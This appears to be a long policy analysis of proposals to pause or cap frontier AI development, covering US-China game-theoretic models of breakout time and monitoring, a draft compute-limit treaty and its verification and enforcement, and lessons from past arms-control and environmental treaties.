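| Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 25% on safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses only older models in research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

With no foreign rival, rules that rely on older models or a risk ceiling reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively. In the first column, these rules do worse than racing because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower, which has poorer safety practices, then catches up. This is another argument for starting with a compute cap, which spreads the delay more evenly.

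The gap between the columns is even more important. The first column applies only if whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other, for example by intervening defensively. If it cannot, none of these measures reduces the chance of catastrophe below 86%. The percentages also start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development carries a 75% risk, so they are better for comparing policies than for making predictions.

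Under the first assumption, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, only slightly less than the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. An agreement helps by allowing a longer pause, which lowers the risk to 7% at 24 months and 2.3% at 36 months. But if the danger continues until both countries finish, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk.

### Breakout time shrinks even when everyone obeys

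A long pause also has the weakness that breakout time shrinks as it goes on. Breakout time, which Gan calls catch-up time, is how long a country that cheats would need to reach the agreed limit. It shrinks because the limit stays fixed during a pause while each country keeps adding compute.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier with today's compute. Its compute doubles every year, and doubling the compute halves the time needed. If the project started after two years, it would have four times the compute and need 3 months. If it started after five years, the length of Plan A's pause, it would need about 11 days.

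Gan's follower speeds up less:

| Sprint begins | Illustration | Gan's follower |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 months | 12 months |
| After one year | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 3 months | 5.7 months |

In his example, compute doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only once a year because of the square-root rule, as in the illustration. The two results differ because the follower closes much of the gap by copying, which does not get faster as compute grows. If the follower copies nothing, breakout time after two years falls to 28% of its original length, close to the illustration's 25%.

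Doubling every six months is the same as growing fourfold a year, which is the limit Plan A places on compute production in its second phase. If that limit stayed the same during the pause, the United States and China could obey it and still lose warning time as fast as Gan's countries do.

Gan then asks how long both countries would go on paying for enough monitoring. He gives each country 2.5 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 0.6 for waiting while the other breaks out. Monitoring produces m findings a month on average, so it catches a cheater within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught falls back to the racing payoff of 1. Cheating therefore does not pay if

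m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/w = 0.383/w.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Monitoring at an intensity of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that intensity, the window must be at least 6.9 months. Breakout time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and the countries then prefer racing to accepting the monitoring they would need.

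The payoffs are invented, so nobody should read 18.9 months as a forecast. It is more useful to see what moves the date:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
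| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

None of these changes would make the agreement last through a five-year pause. Gan's example is a three-year pause that begins when AI can automate engineering, whereas Plan A's pause begins later, when models equal top experts. A sprint from that point would probably be faster than in Gan's example, because the models would be much better at research.

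Plan A would also make the two countries more alike. Total research transparency removes most of the American advantage in methods, which leaves less for a Chinese project to learn. In Gan's example, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader breaks out in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and cooperation never starts unless monitoring becomes cheaper. The point at which cooperation ends can shift even if China does not reach equality. In a variant where the follower's own research is about a quarter as fast as the leader's, roughly what IFP's compute estimate implies, cooperation lasts 8 months.

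### What a long pause demands of inspectors

Inspectors have to detect cheating faster each year that the pause lasts. An alarm is useful only if detection and response together take less than the breakout time. If a response takes one month, inspectors in the illustration have 11 months to find a sprint at the start of the pause, but only two months once it has lasted two years. Gan warns that a fixed standard can fail without anyone noticing. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year would suit the beginning of his pause. After a year of compliance, however, a sprint needs only 8.6 months, so an alarm in the tenth month would meet the rule but come too late.

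The other way to preserve warning time is to limit compute during the pause. If the compute available for a sprint stayed constant, the breakout time in the illustration would remain 12 months. That would mean forgoing new data centres that could serve customers or do safety research, and Plan A expresses reluctance to do so. A compromise would let the stock of compute grow only as fast as inspection improves.

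A hidden stock of chips from before 2029 cannot grow if inspectors track every new chip, so a secret project that relied on it would speed up only through better algorithms. Declared data centres would keep growing, and by 2035 a government that expelled the inspectors and turned all its data centres over to research would have vastly more compute for this than any hidden site. Counting chips would give no warning of such a decision. This fits the authors' view that breakdown is the larger risk, and it makes their plan for destroying compute more than optional.

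Monitoring at the level Gan calculates would deter a government that weighs its expected gains, but it would not reliably stop one that tried to cheat anyway. At the start of the pause, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detecting it in time reaches 32%, so a breakout would still succeed about two times in three. To reduce that chance of success to 10%, the countries would need more than three times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for in his example.

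The threat to restart also has to be credible. If a race is extremely dangerous, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting. When Gan uses the 80% risk from his simulation instead of the milder payoffs, the leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so the countries may reject even good terms.

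### The political will that the plan assumes

Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Friedman makes a more precise objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Being able to see where the chips are does not make governments want to limit them. The scenario is presented as a way to stress-test the policy, he writes, but it simply assumes the political transformation that the policy needs.

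The authors agree that Plan A is unlikely, but they recommend it and consider it "plausible enough to aim for". Friedman reports that individual authors put its chances at 3 to 15%, while the summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into a more compelling plan.

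That reply is a fair answer to critics who treat the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't answer Friedman's objection. The scenario does suggest where the political will might come from. As *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it, public demand grows as more models shock people the way Claude Mythos did and as more people worry about jobs. So far the two presidents have only talked of "joint guardrails", and an agreement in 2029 would probably be up to Trump's successor.

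Political will would also have to last through hard decisions after signing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how governments would see all use of compute, but provides no real procedures for deciding what to do with that knowledge. Two governments could disagree about whether a published training method was too dangerous to use. Without a way to settle such disputes, they might start to treat every one as a reason to leave the agreement.

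An agreement that lasted from 2029 to 2040 would span three American presidential terms. Friedman cites the authors' estimate of a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 6% a year, and the deal has roughly an even chance of lasting intact until the restart. According to the interview summary, the authors put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A.

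## A draft treaty with compute limits: how it would be checked and enforced

Plan A has no worked-out way for the two governments to settle disputes, but a draft treaty published eight months earlier does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, which cover inspections, penalties, withdrawal and limits on training. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a much longer halt than Plan A's five-year pause. People could keep using existing AI models, but nobody could make general-purpose AI more capable until the danger had passed, which might take decades.

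The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, but either council member could veto its actions. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

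### What the treaty would limit

The treaty counts the operations (FLOP) that go into training a model and sets two thresholds:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, nobody may train a model, apart from exceptions such as self-driving cars and medical technology.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, a developer must first report its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
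- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, developers need no permission.

Models that already exist may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. These limits are low compared with the compute already used to train many models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

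The draft treaty would require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster could not easily perform enough operations to break the ban. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather all larger clusters, though according to the treaty's appendix, the smallest of these are expected to take up to two years.

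A limit on compute would fail if better methods let developers build more capable models with less of it. The treaty therefore also restricts research on training general-purpose models, on spreading training across many small sites, and on designing and making better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that a handful of people trying a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

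AI models that do research have made this part of the plan harder. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Since then OpenAI, by its own account, has come to rely on AI agents for much of its research, so a data centre running only permitted models could do forbidden research. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do, which is far more intrusive than checking that nobody is training a new one.

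### Checking declared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' job into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two manageable. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared chip is doing, the treaty requires its operator to switch it off. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China's growing chip industry complicates this, since inspectors would need access to its factories too.

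Several methods could show how declared chips are being used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adds a way to record everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world. The main methods compare as follows, with Ansari's ratings for all but network recording:

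| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Gaps between the chips that factories make and those that owners declare | Chips that left the factory before tracking began | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Site inspection | Chips at a known site | Sites nobody suspects, and activity between visits | Ready |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady use of electricity | Whether the load is AI training or, say, a climate simulation | Ready for rough checks |
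| Software that classifies workloads | AI training, with 95% accuracy in tests | Possibly training disguised as other work, which nobody has tested systematically | Ready where operators cooperate |
| Network recording | Data entering and leaving a cluster | Undeclared clusters | Research proposal |
| Rerunning declared training | False claims about a training run | Runs at undeclared sites | Needs research |
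| Meters inside chips | The number of operations each chip performs | Older chips without a secure meter | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

To make reruns possible, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks one interval, repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks whether the result matches the later one. Both governments would have to trust the computers that repeat the training, and Ansari describes a proposal for a neutral cluster that the governments would choose together.

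Inspectors could also restrict what chips can do. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one did, so slow cables would let a data centre serve customers but not train models. This works less well as distributed training improves. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

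Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with human inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. Relying on inspectors would make the treaty possible sooner but more intrusive, and would require a large trained staff.

Some preparation could start without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods that a later agreement could adopt, such as video inspections and audits of cloud providers. IFP wants the US government and industry to build one fully verifiable data centre, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute in other countries without those countries' help.

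### Finding hidden chips

Large sites are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s is easier to hide because its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

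Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many ordinary businesses also use 0.1 megawatts.

Sales records can help find smaller sites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state concealed its chips. They warn that the 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

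By Scher and colleagues' figures, a small hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's 10^24 limit in 12 days. In a year, it could put about 30 times that much computing into one model. The treaty's limits on training are therefore much stricter than satellites could enforce, so it depends heavily on sales records, spies and informants.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement has fallen by a factor of three each year. If C is the compute needed when the treaty begins, then after t years a developer needs only

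C / 3^t.

The treaty's two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so this rate of progress would close the gap in ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. After that, a week of training on 16 undeclared H100s, without anyone's permission, could produce a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned. If the restrictions on research cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, closing the gap would take about 11 years.

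Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute on its own. An approach that needed far fewer chips could undermine the treaty with little warning.

To keep up with a threefold yearly gain, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two. Each reduction would bring more owners under the treaty and require inspectors to find smaller sites. This is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips, though Scher and colleagues dislike having to do so.

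A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce at first but would leave less room for algorithmic progress. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) to 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that thousandfold difference equals more than six years of progress.

Someone would also have to decide when to lower the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly and use a broad set of tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, the panel would reduce the limit, leaving a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the technical body could test models from approved training runs for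 the same purpose. Neither method would reveal an advance kept within a secret project.

The technical body's director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the limits from pressure to relax them. The consensus requirement also makes the limits hard to tighten, and a fixed limit becomes weaker every year. A deadlock would do less damage if the threshold fell automatically unless both countries agreed to hold it.

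### One violation, from suspicion to response

Suppose a Chinese defence agency hides 5,000 smuggled H100s in a disused paper mill. (The procedure would be the same for a secret American site.) The chips could reach the 10^24 limit in a little over two days. In three months, they could train one model with nearly 40 times that much computing.

**Suspicion.** The site draws about 5 megawatts, so satellites might well miss it, and its steady electricity use could pass for that of a working paper mill. A whistleblower is more likely to expose it. The treaty forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and requires countries to offer them and their families asylum or similar protection. The violation may never come to light unless someone reports it, so suppose a technician contacts American officials.

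**Sharing the evidence.** The United States could take the tip to the technical body, but the treaty requires that body to share everything it receives with both Washington and Beijing. The treaty protects informants' names, but a detailed account of the mill might still reveal the source. American officials might therefore hold back their best evidence, which would make it harder to convince other countries. A president in the middle of trade talks might not raise the matter at all.

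**Asking for an explanation**

China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The agency could describe the mill as a military data centre that does no AI work. In those five days, the mill's chips could perform another 2 × 10^24 operations.

**Inspection.** The United States can then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council approves, China must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both countries have to accept the inspectors. The inspectors would probably find the chips, but the agency could already have sent a copy of its model somewhere else.

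However, the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so China, as a member, could block the visit. This is the most serious weakness in the procedure, because the treaty has to work above all between the two countries that hold the vetoes. A rule that inspections go ahead unless the whole council votes against them would fix it, but each country may be unwilling to give the other that power over its military sites.

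If inspectors got in and found the chips, the council would still have to determine that China had broken the treaty, and China could block that decision too. If it did, the United States would have to either accept the violation or respond alone.

### Penalties when no authority stands above the parties

No court can punish the United States or China. The draft treaty would let its council demand closer monitoring, make a violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force, but if the violator were a member of the council, the council would need its consent. The treaty also proposes appealing to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China also have vetoes.

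Either country could still restrict trade, freeze assets or deny visas on its own. Such penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, because its companies lose customers and suppliers. Other governments may be reluctant to join in, particularly if they have not seen the evidence. A violator may therefore expect the sanctions to be weak or short.

The treaty permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort. A country with credible evidence that another is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules may sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The country taking action doesn't need the council's approval first, but it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured response.

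Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. But the threat is hardest to believe when a violation is small. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. That would include a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model anyone can download. Few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over a run that size. A cheater could exceed the limits a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to strike.

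A large violation would justify a stronger response, but by then the cheater might already have a dangerous model. Destroying chips does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. A government under attack might also doubt that the strikes would stop at data centres, and its promise not to retaliate is at least as hard to enforce as its promise not to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

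The permission to use force could also become a pretext for attacking a rival's economy. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China can block a finding against itself.

Remote controls could make punishment less violent. Scher and colleagues describe "killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's declared clusters, though their draft treaty omits the switches. Another option is a chip that needs a regularly renewed licence from several governments. In Ansari's design, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. These devices need more development, and hidden chips might not have them. Many states would also refuse to give foreigners such power over their computing. In an unrelated crisis, a government that feared losing its data centres might shut down the other side's first.

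### The price of leaving

The treaty has no end date. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it must hand over its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence.

These terms are meant to stop a country from building up computing power under the treaty and then leaving to race. They would work mainly against a government that wanted to leave peacefully. One that planned to race could expel the inspectors and keep its chips, since only sanctions or force could take them away. The terms might also discourage countries from joining. A future US president, for example, could not leave lawfully without giving up most of the country's AI hardware.

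### Secrecy, sovereignty and political will

Developers would have to show inspectors their training code and data, which are valuable secrets, and any military or intelligence data centre above the chip limit would need some form of monitoring. The treaty limits copying and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Those exceptions may be necessary to get the two militaries to agree, but they would be most useful to a government that wanted to hide a project in a military base. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, but warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop enforcement before technical limits do.

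Other countries would have even less control. The United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves, and the changes would bind every member. Any inspection report on a French or Indian data centre would go to Washington and Beijing. More countries could join the council, but each new member would add a veto. Ryan's objection to Amodei's coalition of democracies, that countries have less reason to obey rules they did not help write, applies here too.

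The treaty would also give governments new power over their own citizens. A government that tracks AI researchers and controls where computing takes place could use the same tools against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that danger but consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their case for accepting the danger is less convincing if superintelligence is decades away, because the treaty's new powers would then be the more immediate threat.

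Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. But a leader could accept that estimate and still refuse to sign for fear that a rival would cheat. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first.

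They therefore suggest reaching the full treaty in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and work together on verification. The two countries would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come later. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles one of these early measures, but neither country has yet promised to tell the other before it trains a new frontier model.

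## Past treaties: why some restraint lasted and some did not

The United States and the Soviet Union were nuclear rivals who barely trusted each other, yet in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as evidence that rivals can check one another. At the same time, the Soviet Union was running a vast secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty that did not provide for inspections.

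### The INF Treaty: a permanent ban with temporary inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It grew out of a 1979 decision by the NATO countries to seek talks about the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles while preparing to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in 1983, but formal talks resumed in 1985, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Supporters of chip export controls could cite this as a case of pressure leading to a deal, though the change of Soviet leader in 1985 probably mattered at least as much.

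The Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States. The two sides exchanged lists of 1,752 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones. By May 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles in all, in stages, with an interim ceiling after 29 months and none of these missiles left after three years.

Under the INF Treaty, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, later falling to 10, for a total of up to 185 over 13 years. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a larger missile that the treaty allowed, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Americans had to make sure no SS-20 left the plant in one of that missile's canisters. They were therefore allowed to measure the canisters' contents. A commission settled practical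 disputes. It met 26 times in 13 years and made 16 changes to the inspection procedures, according to the U.S. Department of State.

Negotiators also tried to prepare for new technology. In May 1988 they agreed in an exchange of notes that the ban covered missiles carrying weapons based on "current or future technologies". Even so, Russia later complained about American armed drones, target missiles, and launchers in Romania.

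The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ran out in 2001. American intelligence believes that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test a missile to any range from a fixed launcher if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

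Two former directors of the American inspection agency wrote in Defense One (2020) that inspection failures did not cause the treaty to collapse. That is fair to the inspectors, since inspections had ended years earlier. Continuing them might have deterred Russia, but inspectors could visit only listed sites and might still have missed the missile.

The American response was slow, with eleven years passing between the first suspicions and withdrawal from the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States noticed worrying activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in 2014. Russia denied the violation, asked how the Americans knew, and did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its name in 2017. In January 2019,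 Russia reportedly offered to show the missile if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania were harmless. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, and withdrew that August after the six months' notice the treaty required.

The treaty also did not limit other countries. China never joined, so it was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* suggests that Russia may have decided to cheat as early as 2007, when its proposal to extend the ban to other countries failed. Since the treaty ended, both former parties have developed new missiles of this kind, and Russia has dropped its own moratorium on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

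### START: limits that outlived the inspections

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) dealt with longer-range nuclear weapons, which neither side was willing to abolish. START I, signed in 1991, cut each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, in three phases over seven years. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, again with seven years to comply. With phased cuts, neither country had to disarm far ahead of the other, and each could watch the other's progress before going further.

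New START gave every missile and heavy bomber an identifying number. The parties exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of changes, and could make up to 18 inspections a year to compare the records with what was on a base. This exchange gave each side a reason to stay in the treaty, because a military that can see its rival's forces has less need to plan for the worst.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Data exchanges also ended, but both governments said they were keeping to the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*. The limits appear to have lasted almost six years without inspectors. Satellites could still detect silos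 and submarines, but not the number of warheads on each missile, and a few hundred extra warheads would have changed little between countries that already had thousands.

New START allowed one extension, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States let the deadline pass without replying, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). RFE/RL reported that an American official called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". The United States wanted to include China, which refused, and Russia wanted limits on Britain and France.

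*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

In the simple game with a known last period, both parties race from the start. The United States and Russia did not race under New START, which suggests that an agreement with a fixed term can still work while it is in force. But the fixed term meant that restraint ended by default when the two governments could not agree on what should follow.

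### The Biological Weapons Convention: a promise nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because it defines banned agents by their purpose instead of listing them, it also covers organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972. But this makes violations hard to recognise, since a tank of bacteria may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner plans to do with it.

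The convention did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for inspectors but has the same flaw, because a suspected council member can block an inspection.

The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little extra value in biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of officially civilian laboratories and factories, and at its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the American renunciation was a trick. The United States really had stopped but had given the Soviet Union no way to confirm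 it, and a unilateral slowdown in AI may fail to reassure a rival for the same reason.

The first strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. British and American teams then visited some civilian sites, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia faced no serious penalty.

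Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. The convention is still in force, but most members have no use for biological weapons, so its survival is weak evidence that it restrained the countries that did want them. One of the three governments that served as its official custodians violated it for its first 17 years.

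### The Montreal Protocol: rules that could tighten

By the mid-1980s scientists had good evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the parties have since ended almost all production of the chemicals the original agreement covered.

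The Montreal Protocol's trade rules did much to persuade countries to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, or import certain products containing those chemicals from them. Each new member made it more expensive for the rest to stay out, which moved the situation from a prisoner's dilemma towards a trust dilemma. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund financed by richer members paid their additional costs of switching to substitutes.

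The protocol also lets its parties update the limits as the science changes. Expert panels review the evidence and the available substitutes at least every four years. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both rich and poor members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The change binds every party after about six months, without new ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that forward to 1996 for richer countries.

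An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its schedule more easily than anything in the missile treaties. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose something similar, an expert panel that would lower a training limit as algorithms improve. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, however, either the United States or China could block tighter limits, which no single country can do under the Montreal Protocol.

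Violations also came to light without a defector. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years. Air samples pointed to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. When Russia could not meet the treaty's 1996 deadline, it told the other parties, which gave it money and a new timetable while restricting its exports. Such help works for a country that cannot comply, but it would do less to deter one that hopes to win a race.

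The chemical industry had an easier choice than AI companies do. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could sell the substitutes, so the stricter rules that closed the CFC market also gave it a new one.

### Longer gaps between releases

*START* has also inspired a proposal for AI companies. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, argues that rivals accept gradual, reciprocal limits more readily than an immediate stop. It proposes a minimum gap between one company's frontier releases. The gap would start about two weeks longer than usual and grow by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would spend the extra time on outside testing and review. If one defected, the others could shorten their gaps again.

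Suppose a company normally releases a frontier model every six weeks, which is within the range the post assumes. Its next three gaps would be 8, 10 and 12 weeks, so it would reach the lower ceiling after 30 weeks, having released three models instead of five. Reaching a 24-week ceiling would take 144 weeks, or nearly three years.

The small steps are the best part of the idea. A company that honours one step loses only two weeks if a rival cheats, and everybody can see a release date. The scheme would work well when companies barely trust each other, if nobody expects dangerous capabilities within those three years.

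But the scheme would delay releases without pacing development. Longer gaps between releases might make pacing harder to sustain, because public releases are one of the main ways rivals see each other's progress. Embedded evaluators would have to provide the information lost through the delays. An agreement between competitors on release dates would also raise the antitrust problem, even with safety reviews attached.

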